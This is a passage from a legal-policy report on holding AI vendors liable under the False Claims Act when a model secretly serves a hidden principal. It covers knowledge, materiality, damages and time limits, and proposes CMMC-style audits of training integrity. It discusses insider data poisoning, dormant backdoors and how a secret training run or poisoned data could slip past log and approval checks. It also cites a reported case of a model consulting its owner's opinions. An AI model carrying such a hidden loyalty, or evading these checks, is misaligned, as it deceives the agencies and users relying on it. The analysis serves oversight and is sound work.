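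In version A, the engineer knows everything, but it is doubtful that this knowledge can be imputed to the company if the engineer acted for an outsider or had little authority. If it can't, the government must show that someone else at the company was reckless or deliberately ignorant, or that the way the company was organised amounted to recklessness or deliberate ignorance.

### When carelessness becomes reckless disregard

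The D.C. Circuit equates reckless disregard with "aggravated gross negligence", which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. The court quoted a 1986 Senate report that described contractors as having only a "limited duty to inquire". How these standards apply to AI training is untested, but varying the facts of version A can suggest what might count as reckless disregard.

Suppose 60 employees can each change the final training data without a second person's approval. If nobody at the company had considered that one of them might plant a secret loyalty in the model, this poor security is probably only negligence. It looks much more like recklessness if the official who signed the attestation had read a memo from the head of security warning of exactly that. As research on secret loyalties becomes better known, a company's claim that it was unaware of the risk will also become harder to believe.

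Ignored alerts are stronger evidence because they concern a particular model. If a monitoring tool flags unexplained changes to the dataset on three nights, and the security manager dismisses all three alerts because the release date is close, the government can argue that the manager consciously took a risk. The company would have a reasonable answer if the tool produced 500 alerts a week and nearly all were harmless, but a poor one if the tool rarely raised an alert and the company's own rules required an investigation each time.

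An unread audit log is different from an employee who knows what happened. The company doesn't know what the log contains merely by storing it, even if it fully records what the engineer did. Collective knowledge doesn't change this, because nobody has read the log. The reason nobody read it matters. The company was probably negligent if the staff who should have read it were overworked. But if a manager suspected tampering and told them not to read the log until the attestation was signed, that is deliberate ignorance.

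The signer's confidence in the statement also matters. In *SuperValu*, the Supreme Court cited an old principle of fraud law that a person can be liable for stating something as fact when aware that they neither know nor believe it. An official who states flatly that a model has no hidden loyalty, knowing that nobody has tested for one, risks liability under that principle. An official who believes the statement because a serious audit found nothing is in a far better position, even though current audits miss many hidden behaviours.

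### After the company finds out

Suppose the vendor in version A discovers the loyalty just after sending its 20th invoice. Because scienter depends on what the defendant believed at the time of each claim, the discovery doesn't turn the first 20 invoices into knowing falsehoods. But if the vendor says nothing and sends the other 16, it does so with actual knowledge. At current rates, the penalties for those 16 alone would be between $228,928 and $457,904, before any damages.

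A bank's settlement in January 2026 shows how an employer can incur liability after it finds evidence of an employee's fraud. A branch manager had conspired to obtain pandemic relief loans for shell companies. According to Gibson Dunn, the bank detected suspicious patterns, investigated, and flagged some of the loans to the Small Business Administration. But it then asked the government to forgive those loans, along with others it hadn't investigated. The bank agreed to pay about $7.7 million. The government faulted it for continuing to submit claims after it had compelling evidence of the fraud.

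What a company does after it discovers a problem can also influence how a jury sees its earlier conduct. In August 1984, the Bank of New England learned that investigators were looking into its customer's withdrawals. It could still have reported the latest one by the legal deadline but didn't. Bownes allowed the jury to treat this inaction as evidence of the bank's state of mind when the withdrawals were made. An AI company that deletes logs after discovering a problem may therefore find it hard to persuade a jury that it didn't already know.

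Contractors may also have to report what they find. Since November 2008, acquisition rules have required them to tell the government when they have credible evidence of an FCA violation connected with a contract, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit's Civil False Claims Act Decision Provides Clarity For Government Contractors*. The duty covers FCA violations, so a fault in the model alone may not trigger it. A vendor that knew nothing could argue that it committed no violation, although the engineer may have committed one by causing the company to submit false claims. The 72-hour notice requirement in GSA's clause could also apply if the tampering breached one of the clause's duties. A vendor that reports within 30 days of discovery may qualify for reduced damages under the FCA.

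A company can also be liable for a *reverse* false claim, in which it knowingly conceals or improperly avoids a debt to the government. Gibson Dunn reports a $15 million jury verdict in March 2026 against a contractor accused of avoiding payment for lost government property. In May, an operator of psychiatric hospitals and its top executives agreed to pay $32 million after the operator allegedly kept Medicare payments that its own consultants had identified as overpayments.

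The AI vendor's duty to repay any of the $20 million it had already billed is less certain. The FCA defines an obligation as an "established duty" to pay, and in 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that a potential or contingent duty doesn't count. If the contract promised a refund for a compromised model, the duty would be fairly clear. Without such a term, the vendor could argue that it owed nothing until someone decided how much less the model had been worth.

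An audit is more likely to produce a worrying but ambiguous result than clear proof that an employee tampered with the model, and the vendor may spend months investigating while invoices fall due. The vendor has scienter if it is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its claims are false, even if it isn't certain. Its safest course is to tell the agency about the result before sending the next invoice.

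### Does the law reward not looking?

A company that never audits its model can't be accused of ignoring a worrying result. Investigations also create evidence, as Raytheon's warning to other contractors did. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company is legally safer if nobody examines its model.

Congress defined "knowingly" in 1986 with this problem in mind. The Senate report condemned the "ostrich-like" conduct of corporate officers who avoid learning about false claims their subordinates submit. Tatel relied on that history when he rejected the collective knowledge theory. If a company's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, he wrote, the government may be able to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard without adding up what the company's employees knew.

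That answer works well against a company that suspects a problem and chooses not to investigate, but less well against one that never becomes suspicious, because under *SuperValu* even deliberate ignorance requires awareness of a substantial risk. Secret loyalties make this gap wider than usual. Unsafe software tends to produce complaints and failed tests, but a well-hidden loyalty may produce no warning until someone searches for it. If courts decide that the Act also covers risks too obvious to miss, the gap will shrink, though a vendor could still dispute how obvious the risk was.

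Honest companies still have good reason to audit their models, because a careful audit that finds nothing is good evidence that the company wasn't reckless. O'Melveny advises AI companies to test and audit their systems before and after deployment, with FCA exposure in mind. For other companies, the contract is a better remedy than the scienter rule. If a vendor signs an attestation "after reasonable inquiry" but never inquired, the government could prove that the vendor knew the statement was false without showing that anyone but the engineer knew about the loyalty.

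## Is a hidden behaviour material, and what are the damages?

A vendor that knowingly lied about its model is liable under the FCA only if the lie was material to the government's decision to pay. If the model serves a hidden principal, the damages depend mostly on how much that loyalty reduced the model's value. Materiality is probably easier to prove in such a case. The loss in value is harder to prove because the model may have done everything its users asked.

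### The *Escobar* test

The Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) concerned Yarushka Rivera, a teenager who received counselling at a Massachusetts clinic. Medicaid, a joint federal and state health programme, paid for it. In 2009 she reacted badly to a drug prescribed by a supposed psychiatrist, who was actually a nurse with no authority to prescribe without supervision. Rivera died of a seizure that October, aged 17. Of the five professionals who had treated her, only one had the proper licence, and about 23 employees lacked licences to provide mental health services. The clinic had still billed Medicaid using codes for services such as individual therapy. These facts come from her mother and stepfather's complaint, which the Court assumed to be true.

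The Court rejected the Justice Department's argument that a breach is material whenever the vendor knows that the government could lawfully refuse to pay because of it. Under that view, it reasoned, if the government required contractors to state that they complied with the entire U.S. Code, failing to mention any violation would always be material.

The Court called the materiality standard "demanding". Materiality depends on how the falsehood affects, or would probably affect, the behaviour of the party that receives it. A minor breach is not material. If the vendor knows that the government usually refuses to pay over a particular breach, that is evidence of materiality. But if the government pays a claim in full despite actual knowledge of the breach, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement wasn't material.

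The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the clinic's breaches met this standard. The First Circuit then allowed the family's lawsuit to proceed, according to Justia's *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016).

### What later courts have added

Later cases have mostly depended on what the government knew and what it did next. In *United States v. Triple Canopy* (2017), a security company supplied guards for an air base in Iraq who couldn't pass a marksmanship test, and its supervisors allegedly falsified their scorecards. The Fourth Circuit held that the government had adequately alleged materiality. It relied partly on common sense and partly on the cover-up, since a company has little reason to falsify records about something its customer doesn't care about. The government also declined to renew the contract.

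*United States ex rel. Harman v. Trinity Industries* (2017) reached the opposite result. Trinity made steel units that absorb the impact when a car hits the end of a highway guardrail. It changed the design without telling the Federal Highway Administration, and a competitor who sued over the change won a $663 million judgment. The Fifth Circuit threw out the judgment because the agency, after hearing the allegations, had confirmed in writing that the units were eligible for federal money. An AI vendor accused of making an "undisclosed modification" would probably cite this case.

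The same reasoning can defeat claims about where a product came from. Baker Botts cites a 2018 trial-court decision, *United States ex rel. Folliard v. Comstor*, in which breaches of country-of-origin rules weren't material because the government kept buying despite knowing about them.

Continued payment is weaker evidence that a false statement was immaterial when the law requires the government to pay. In *United States ex rel. Bibby v. Mortgage Investors Corporation* (2021), a lender had allegedly charged veterans forbidden fees and certified that it hadn't. The Department of Veterans Affairs continued to honour its guarantees of the loans, but the law required this once investors held the loans. The Eleventh Circuit therefore considered the department's other reactions, such as warning lenders and auditing more loans, and left materiality to a jury.

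In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a criminal fraud case, the Supreme Court held that winning a contract by lying can be fraud even if the victim suffers no financial loss. A painting contractor had falsely promised to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Court cited the demanding materiality standard as one limit on this kind of liability.

Gibson Dunn describes a bill introduced in Minnesota in April 2026 that would amend the state's false claims law so that the government's continued payment despite knowledge of fraud doesn't settle materiality.

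### Would a hidden loyalty be material?

An agency would hardly pay for an intelligence-analysis model if it knew that the model secretly served a foreign government. In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court gave the example of a government order for guns that doesn't specify that they must shoot. If the supplier knows that the government routinely cancels contracts for guns that don't shoot, it knows that whether they shoot is material. Similarly, an agency shouldn't have to specify that a model must not serve a foreign government, but it would still need a false statement or half-truth to base its case on.

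The case about SAIC's undisclosed conflicts of interest is a closer parallel. Judge Tatel likened the advice SAIC gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to 87-octane petrol sold to a government that had ordered 91-octane. NRC contracting staff also testified that they wouldn't have awarded the contracts or paid under them if they had known about the conflicts.

But the size of the loyalty matters. An agency might overlook a hidden bias that makes a model describe its developer's products a little too warmly when it summarises meeting notes. The government would have a stronger case if a model with that bias recommended which products to buy.

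A vendor could also argue that agencies know current audits miss many hidden behaviours and buy models anyway. But accepting a general risk is different from accepting a known defect. People buy used cars knowing that some have faulty brakes, but they wouldn't knowingly buy one that did. The government would have more trouble with the Pentagon's agreement with xAI, worth up to $200 million, which was announced in July 2025, days after users reported that Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions. That one agreement doesn't show that the officials who made it knew about the behaviour or regarded it as a loyalty. If agencies repeatedly bought models they knew had loyalties, it would be much harder to argue that such loyalties were material.

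A hidden loyalty can be material before anyone has proved that it exists. The Supreme Court quoted a 1931 New York case about a seller who told a buyer about two planned streets but not about a third that might cut through the land. The undisclosed street was material because no one could reasonably say that the buyer would have signed if "informed of the likelihood" of it. A worrying audit result that a vendor conceals may therefore be material even if it was ambiguous.

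A hidden loyalty can be material even if it never activates. Materiality depends on what the agency would have done if it had known, and an agency may refuse to pay for a model that could later act against its interests.

### Can a contract make a term material by saying so?

The government has tried to settle materiality in advance by labelling requirements as material. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to identify relevant disclosure requirements "as material to eligibility and payment under the contract".

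Under the memorandum, M-26-04, this label is meant to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a problem. The memorandum doesn't mention the FCA. The label's purpose might help a vendor. If the agency normally responds to a breach by requesting a correction and ends the contract only after a refusal, the vendor can argue that a breach alone wouldn't have stopped payment. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, where a hidden loyalty could do the most damage, and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

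Executive Order 14173, which President Trump signed in January 2025, is much more explicit about fraud liability. It requires every federal contract and grant to include a term in which the recipient agrees that its compliance with federal anti-discrimination law is material to payment. The term must cite the FCA's definition of materiality. Recipients must also certify that they operate no diversity programmes that violate those laws.

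The first settlement under the Justice Department's related enforcement initiative came in April 2026, when a technology company agreed to pay about $17.1 million. Gibson Dunn reports that the alleged conduct began in January 2019, six years before the order, so the government's theory can't have rested on the order's new label alone. That label doesn't change what agencies did when they paid the earlier invoices. Brenna Jenny of the Justice Department has argued instead that compliance with anti-discrimination law is a core condition of receiving federal money. Gibson Dunn expects materiality to remain in dispute, partly because earlier administrations encouraged diversity programmes.

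In 2010 Judge Tatel wrote that contract language linking a requirement to payment "may well constitute dispositive evidence of materiality". Six years later, in *Escobar*, the Supreme Court said that such language is relevant but not automatically decisive. If it were enough by itself, agencies could attach it to every term, and vendors could not tell which requirements mattered.

There are still good arguments for using a label. The Court noted in *Escobar* that, under tort law, a fact can be material if a reasonable person would consider it important or if the speaker knows that this particular listener does. A label is direct evidence of the second. It also helps prove scienter in the D.C. Circuit, where the government must show that the vendor knew a requirement was material. An engineer or official who has read "we will not pay for a model with an undisclosed loyalty" can hardly claim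 they thought the requirement was a formality.

A materiality label is most persuasive if it covers a few specific terms and the agency acts on it. If an agency labels 60 clauses as material and never enforces any of them, a judge has little reason to take the label seriously. Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Vendors could use the same facts to argue that the government doesn't care about their answers. An agency that wants its label to count in court should record cases in which it rejected a model, suspended one or withheld payment.

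### When the agency can't stop using the model

In month 24 of the hypothetical contract, the agency's testers notice that the model is oddly lenient when assessing companies linked to one investor. Thousands of employees depend on the model, and replacing it would take nine months. The agency pays nine more invoices in full while it looks for a substitute.

The vendor will argue that these nine payments prove the loyalty wasn't material. The government can first answer that *Escobar* refers to payment with *actual knowledge*, while the agency had only a suspicion. That answer becomes weaker with every test that confirms the problem. The nine payments are also weaker evidence of whether the loyalty was material to the first 24, which the agency made before it suspected anything.

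The government could also cite the Eleventh Circuit's ruling about veterans' loans and argue that the agency had no real choice but to keep paying. The comparison is imperfect because the law required the Department of Veterans Affairs to honour its guarantees, whereas nobody required the agency to depend on one AI vendor. But an agency that keeps using a faulty model because it has no replacement need not be indifferent to the fault. A court should find the agency's explanation more convincing if it removed the model from sensitive work, began looking for a replacement and reserved its rights in writing. Withholding part of each payment would also help, since *Escobar* refers to claims paid in full.

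The agency's dependence on the model could hurt its case again when a court calculates damages, because it is hard to claim that a model was worthless while thousands of people were still using it.

### How courts measure the loss

The trial judge in the SAIC case told jurors to calculate damages as the amount the NRC paid beyond what it would have paid had it known about the conflicts, and to ignore the value of SAIC's work. The jury awarded the full amount of the payments in question, $1,973,839.61, which the court tripled. The same jurors awarded $78 for breach of contract, where the judge asked them to value the services.

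The D.C. Circuit held that the instruction was wrong. Judge Tatel explained that damages should put the government in the position it would have been in if the claims had been true. Damages are normally the value the goods or services would have had as promised, minus the value of what the vendor delivered. If nobody can determine the promised value, the court subtracts the value received from the price paid.

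The government can recover the full price if it proves it received nothing of value. Tatel allowed the government to argue that undisclosed conflicts had completely compromised SAIC's advice, but he refused to presume that such advice is always worthless. SAIC could respond that its work was technically good and that the NRC kept using it. After the case returned to the trial court, both sides asked the trial judge to decide disputed issues without a trial. According to *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, the judge refused, in part because the parties still disputed the damages.

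Courts award the full price more readily when the government gets nothing tangible for itself. *Measuring Damages In FCA Fraudulent Inducement Cases* describes a case in which the court did this for research grants, which it contrasted with ordinary purchases of goods. Tatel also cited the case of TDC, a company hired as an impartial go-between for businesses and private investors. TDC secretly took a financial position of its own, and the court could find that the programme no longer had any value to the government. An agency that bought a model specifically for impartial advice could make a similar argument, though it would be weaker for a model that mostly translates documents.

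Another possible measure of damages is the cost of replacing the model and cleaning up after it. If a coding model may have planted vulnerabilities, the agency might have to check every program the model wrote, which could cost more than the model itself. However, the FCA may not cover such costs. In *United States v. Aerodex* (1972), the Fifth Circuit refused to include the cost of removing and replacing misrepresented aircraft-engine bearings in FCA damages. The government would have a better chance of recovering clean-up costs through a contract claim, which wouldn't triple them. According to Crowell & Moring, GSA's June draft addressed this kind of expense by capping decommissioning liability.

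### What the vendor in the example would owe

The penalties below use the current range of $14,308 to $28,619 per violation, from the Department of Justice's *Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustments for 2025* (2025). A court deciding the case in 2035 would probably use higher figures.

The table applies each measure to the hypothetical contract, which has 36 invoices of $1 million each. It assumes that every invoice was knowingly false, as in version B. The 5 percent loss of value and the $6 million clean-up bill are illustrative, and the clean-up row assumes that a court would allow such costs.

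| Measure of loss | Loss | Trebled | Total with penalties on 36 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | $36 million | $108 million | $108.5 million to $109.0 million |
| Replacement and clean-up | $6 million | $18 million | $18.5 million to $19.0 million |
| 5 percent loss of value | $1.8 million | $5.4 million | $5.9 million to $6.4 million |
| No loss proved | $0 | $0 | $0.5 million to $1.0 million |

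The choice of damages measure changes the total more than a hundredfold, while the penalties make little difference unless the loss is small. Penalising the three annual statements as well as the invoices would raise the maximum by only about $86,000. The trial court in the SAIC case penalised both claims and statements, imposing $577,500 in all.

If the vendor in version A concealed the loyalty after its 20th invoice, the full price of the 16 knowingly false invoices would be $16 million, or $48 million when trebled.

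### If the loyalty never activated

Suppose the model worked perfectly for three years and its loyalty never influenced an answer. The vendor would say that the agency received the service it paid for and that the bottom row of the table applies. It might add that even the penalties were excessive. SAIC argued that the award against it violated the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines, but the D.C. Circuit didn't need to decide the point.

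The government would reply that it had paid for a model it could trust and received one that had performed well only by luck. Tatel's opinion gives that argument some support, because he accepted that a jury could find that "the appearance of bias" had reduced the value of SAIC's work, without requiring proof that any particular advice was biased.

An expert could try to price the risk. If the loyalty had a 1 percent chance of causing $180 million of harm, the expected loss would be $1.8 million, the same as the 5 percent reduction in the table. If the possible harm were $3.6 billion, the expected loss at the same probability would equal the entire contract price. This is a reasonable way to think about a dangerous product, but the government has to prove its damages, and the probability would be little more than a guess. A jury might prefer to ask how much less an informed buyer would have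 paid. For a sensitive military system, the reduction could be the whole price, because no informed buyer would have taken the model.

### Time limits and dormant behaviour

The government can sue under the FCA within six years of a violation, or within three years of the date when the responsible US official knew or should have known the important facts, whichever is later, but no more than ten years after the violation. In *Cochise Consultancy v. United States ex rel. Hunt* (2019), the Supreme Court held that relators can use the later deadline too, even if the government doesn't join the case.

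Each invoice has its own deadline. Suppose the vendor sends the 36 invoices at the end of each month from January 2027 to December 2029, and officials first learn of the loyalty in June 2036. By then, the six-year limit has passed for every invoice. If the government sues on June 1, 2037, it meets the three-year limit, but the ten-year ceiling excludes the five invoices from January to May 2027. The government could still recover up to $93 million in trebled damages on the other 31. If nobody discovers the loyalty until 2040, the government can recover nothing under the FCA.

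These limits suit ordinary fraud better than a loyalty designed to stay dormant. An overcharge is complete when the government pays it, and an auditor can find it in the accounts. A dormant loyalty may leave no sign until it activates or researchers develop a test that detects it. By then, the agency may have retired the model and the vendor may have deleted its training records. A contract can require the vendor to keep the model and its records for ten years, but it can't extend the FCA's ten-year ceiling.

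An agency should also be careful about waiting for certainty. Courts have mostly taken the "responsible official" to be someone at the Justice Department, so an agency tester's suspicion may not start the three-year period, but the six-year period runs regardless. Only the filing has to meet the deadline, so a settlement can come many years later, as it did for Cisco.

### Price, harm and revenue

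FCA damages depend largely on what the government paid, which may bear little relation to the harm a model could cause. Leading AI companies have sold to the government at token prices. In August 2025, OpenAI agreed with GSA to provide ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for one year at $1 per agency. If a model sold on those terms proved secretly loyal, damages of three times the full price would be $3 per agency. The government would have to rely on penalties or persuade a court to count losses far beyond the price.

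Even the largest total in the table, $109 million, is small for a leading developer. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so it takes in that amount in less than three hours. The total is also about 3 percent of the $3.6 billion harm imagined above. The same judgment could bankrupt the 200-person reseller that Baker Botts describes, even though the reseller had no part in training the model.

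## Could senior-official affirmations and outside assessments work for AI?

FCA damages can be tiny compared with a developer's revenue, so an agency would do better to catch a false attestation early than to sue over it years later. The Pentagon designed CMMC to do this for cybersecurity by combining a contractor's own score, an outside assessment and an annual statement from a named senior official. An AI version could check how a developer controlled its training. However, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments in July 2026, before they became a general requirement, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

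### Why self-reporting wasn't enough

Before CMMC, defence contractors promised in their contracts to protect sensitive information, and the Pentagon mostly accepted those promises without checking. In 2019 its Inspector General found that contractors weren't applying the required controls consistently. Congress then told the department to develop a common framework, and CMMC followed in 2020, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

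Contractors objected to the first version's complexity and the price of outside assessments. Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the defence industry, were especially worried. The Pentagon announced a simpler version in November 2021 and completed the rule in October 2024. The rule made most contractors prove that they met existing security requirements, without adding new ones.

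### How CMMC works

The level a contractor needs depends on the information it handles.

| Level | Information | Security requirements | Who assesses, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a contract | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | "Controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified | 110 | The contractor or, for defence-related information, an outside assessor, every three years |
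| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110 plus 24 more | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

At Level 2, a contractor identifies the systems that hold or protect the information, then tests them against the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. The score starts at 110, and each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, so a company can score below zero.

A contractor needs all 110 points for final status. According to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, it can get conditional status with 88 if the rule allows it to fix the remaining gaps later. It then has 180 days to do so. If it misses the deadline, its status expires and it can't win new contracts that require that status.

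The outside assessors work for private organisations authorised by the Cyber AB, a body under contract to the Pentagon. Each organisation must itself pass a Level 2 assessment by Pentagon staff. The organisation sends its findings to both the Pentagon and the contractor, so the contractor can't hide a bad result.

An *affirming official* must sign for the assessment, no matter who does it. The rule, eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), defines this person as a senior representative who is responsible for the company's compliance and has authority to affirm it. At Level 2 the official signs after each assessment and every year after that. If the official doesn't sign, the company's status lapses.

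The statement carries the official's name, title and contact details. Ignyte, a compliance company, points out that a contractor with conditional status must submit one too. The official is therefore vouching for the accuracy of the reported results, and can sign honestly even though those results may include gaps.

The Pentagon can also send its own assessors to check a self-assessed contractor. If they find that the contractor doesn't comply, their result overrides its self-assessment.

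### The roll-out and the suspension

The Pentagon planned four phases. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and requires self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Phase 2 would have made outside assessments a condition of many Level 2 contracts from November 10, 2026. Phase 3 would have added Level 3 a year later, and Phase 4 would have applied the whole scheme from November 2028.

On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department (which calls itself the Department of War) suspended Phase 2. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed the cost to small businesses and said there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline, according to the department's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). Officials must also remove outside and government assessment requirements from active solicitations and contracts, according to Troutman's *Years in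 the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). Contractors must still protect the information.

A task force had 60 days to review the scheme, and Davies didn't rule out cancelling it. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on October 27 that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Phase 2 was still on hold in early November, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* reports that a separate proposed rule on controlled information in federal contracts is moving towards a newer revision of the NIST standard. It also argues that the suspension makes the accuracy of signed self-assessments more important.

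### Does it work?

There is good evidence that self-reporting alone works badly. LOGZONE and MORSECORP each overstated their scores by more than 240 points. They became enforcement cases because their scores were so wrong, though, so they don't show how large the typical error is. The government has checked too few contractors to establish that. The Pentagon's contract management agency had assessed 357 entities by the time of the 2024 rule, according to Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024). Roughly 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, so the agency had assessed the equivalent of fewer than one in 200.

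Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that self-assessed scores reached a record high in 2026 while contractors questioned whether those scores were right. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reports a similar pattern in surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell compliance products or services, so they benefit if contractors feel unprepared. Still, a signer's conscious doubt about a score can be evidence of recklessness.

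The outside assessments failed mostly because there were too few assessors. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. Assessing 80,000 contractors every three years would require each organisation to complete about 290 assessments a year, more than one every working day. GAO found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes experts who think the Pentagon needs thousands of assessors.

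The Pentagon had planned to increase outside assessments slowly. The Coalfire digest gives a forecast of 135 in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth, for a group of 8,350 medium and large companies. Many contractors are continuing to pursue certification voluntarily. In a survey by the compliance firm Redspin, most respondents were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

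These figures don't show whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches. Davies doubts that the Pentagon learns enough from certification. She said in September that "compliance doesn't equal security," because an assessment describes a single moment (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). More than half of the respondents to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause and some reform, although many of them were companies that would have had to pay for assessments. But Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard.

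### What an AI assessor could check

CMMC rests on a published list of requirements, and AI developers have no comparable list for protecting a model from tampering. RAND, a research organisation, has published a framework for keeping model weights secret, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for integrity. They recommend that NIST write voluntary frameworks for AI security. An agency could then make the requirements binding by putting them in a contract.

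A first version could consist of five claims that an assessor could test without determining whether the model has a hidden loyalty, which current methods often can't do.

| Claim | How to check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only listed staff can change the training data, code or weights | Compare the list with active accounts, and attempt a harmless change from an account that isn't on it | A listed employee who abuses their access |
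| Two people approved every change | Search the full change history for missing approvals, and try to push through a harmless change with only one | Two people working together, or a colleague who approves without looking |
| The logs are complete | Carry out harmless test actions and look for them in the logs, and compare logged training runs with the computing time used | Changes by someone who controls both sets of records |
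| The dataset records are complete | Trace random training files back to their records, and random records forward to the files | Malicious text inside a recorded dataset |
| The delivered model is the approved one | Compare the two fingerprints | Tampering before approval |

The assessor should check every change wherever possible, not just a sample. Suppose a developer made 10,000 changes during training and 40 of them lacked a second approval. A random sample of 100 would include at least one of the 40 only about a third of the time. A program that searched the whole history would find all 40 in minutes, if the history was accurate.

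Comparing the logs with computing time could also expose a large secret training run. If the developer's chips ran for 10,000 hours and the logged training runs account for only 9,200, the other 800 need an explanation. The comparison would miss a small secret run, and it would also miss poisoned data in an approved run, because poisoning data takes no extra computing time.

An agency could also borrow CMMC's levels. A developer could assess itself if its model only summarises meeting notes. A model that writes government software would need an outside assessor, and government staff could assess a model that supports intelligence analysis.

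Finding enough assessors should be easier than it was for CMMC, because few companies train the most capable models. The assessments could cover those developers and leave out the many resellers that have no control over training. Expertise is the harder problem, because an assessor would need to understand large training runs well enough to notice when a developer's explanation makes no sense.

### Who signs, and when

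The developer's chief executive and head of security should each sign separately. The chief executive has authority over the whole company, while the head of security is more likely to know whether the controls work. Requiring both signatures also means that a dishonest chief executive would have to deceive the head of security or secure their cooperation. Before either signs, the heads of training and data should confirm in writing the parts they oversee.

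The statement could be short: "The controls in Annex A applied to every change to the models listed in Annex B, apart from the exceptions in Annex C." Annex B would identify each model by its fingerprint. Like CMMC's conditional status, Annex C would let a developer admit a gap and still sign truthfully.

CMMC's timetable is too slow for AI. A three-year-old outside assessment might predate every model the agency uses. It would be more reasonable to assess the developer's controls annually and require a signed statement before the agency first uses each new model.

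The developer should also have to sign again after certain changes. The acquisition rule for CMMC treats a status as "current" only if the contractor's compliance hasn't changed, according to the Federal Register (2025). For an AI model, a new statement could be due when:

- the weights change, which a new fingerprint would reveal
- the developer changes the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation
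- someone gains the power to approve a release alone
- the developer loses logs or finds credible signs of tampering
- the company's owner or chief executive changes.

The fingerprint is a better trigger than the "material change" in GSA's clause, because nobody has to judge whether the change was harmful. But a developer that updates its model every week would need 52 statements a year, and officials who sign that often will stop reading them. A release manager could sign for each small update, and the two senior officials could sign every quarter for all of them.

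CMMC's 180-day grace period would work for gaps a developer can fix quickly, such as an old account that was never closed. But a developer can't recreate missing logs from a finished training run, so a serious gap in a model's records should remain listed as an exception for as long as the agency uses the model.

### Where the comparison breaks down

CMMC protects information that the government shares with a contractor. If a machine shop makes parts for a missile, CMMC covers the drawings on its computers but not the quality of the parts. Davies complained that the scheme doesn't mention the security of manufacturing lines, and an AI developer's equivalent of a manufacturing line is its training system.

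The scheme might not apply to a company that sells the Pentagon a model. It covers contractors that handle the government's information on their own unclassified systems, and it exempts purchases that include only commercial off-the-shelf products. A developer that delivers a standard model to run on government servers could fall outside it on both grounds.

Access limits and logs help protect both secrets and models, and one Level 3 requirement has contractors verify the integrity of their essential software. But protecting a model means controlling who can change it, and secrecy controls mostly limit who can read something. An engineer authorized to read the training data could pass every secrecy check and still poison the data.

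A deeper problem is that CMMC assumes a company's leaders want to keep attackers out. The company chooses the affirming official, describes its own systems and hires its own assessor. This could work fairly well in version A of the hypothetical contract, where the leaders would want to catch the engineer. It works badly in version C, where the chief executive can appoint the people who approve changes and may also control the logs.

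Defenders of the scheme could reply that officials who put their own names to a statement, and may face personal consequences if it is false, have a reason to ask what supports it. Their questions produce emails, test results and written confirmations from staff. They also give employees a chance to refuse, as Brian Markus did at Aerojet when he wouldn't confirm that the company's cybersecurity met federal rules.

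The MORSECORP case shows both the value and the limits of this reply. HaystackID's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* reports that an outside consultant told the company its real score in July 2022, 11 months before the company corrected the score it had reported. The inquiry created a dated record of the real score, which helped the government's case, but it didn't make the company correct its reported score promptly. People who hide a loyalty to gain power might also avoid commissioning an inquiry at all.

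The government could rely less on a developer's leaders by choosing the assessor itself and by requiring the developer to send copies of its logs to an outside custodian as it creates them. A chief executive could then stop the logging but couldn't secretly change the records already sent. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend exercises in which intelligence agencies test the security of AI developers' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison their models. If the test team submitted poisoned data without warning the staff, the agency would see whether the controls work when no one expects a test.

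Version C would remain difficult. Suppose the chief executive asks for 2,000 training examples that make the model favour the executive's interests, two employees approve them, and the logs record everything. All five claims in the table would be true, and both officials could sign without lying. An assessor who checked only the approvals would pass the model. The contract should therefore also require the assessor to read the data from the final stages of training and ask what each unusual set of examples was for.

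## Do certifications against banned suppliers help?

A vendor can say whether it bought something from a particular company much more easily than it can say whether anyone tampered with its model. Federal contractors already have to answer the first question about Huawei, ZTE and a few other Chinese firms, and a separate ban covers the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar ban on Chinese AI models would be easier to enforce than a promise that a model has no hidden loyalty, but it would not address a loyalty that an American developer's own staff installed.

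### The two bans

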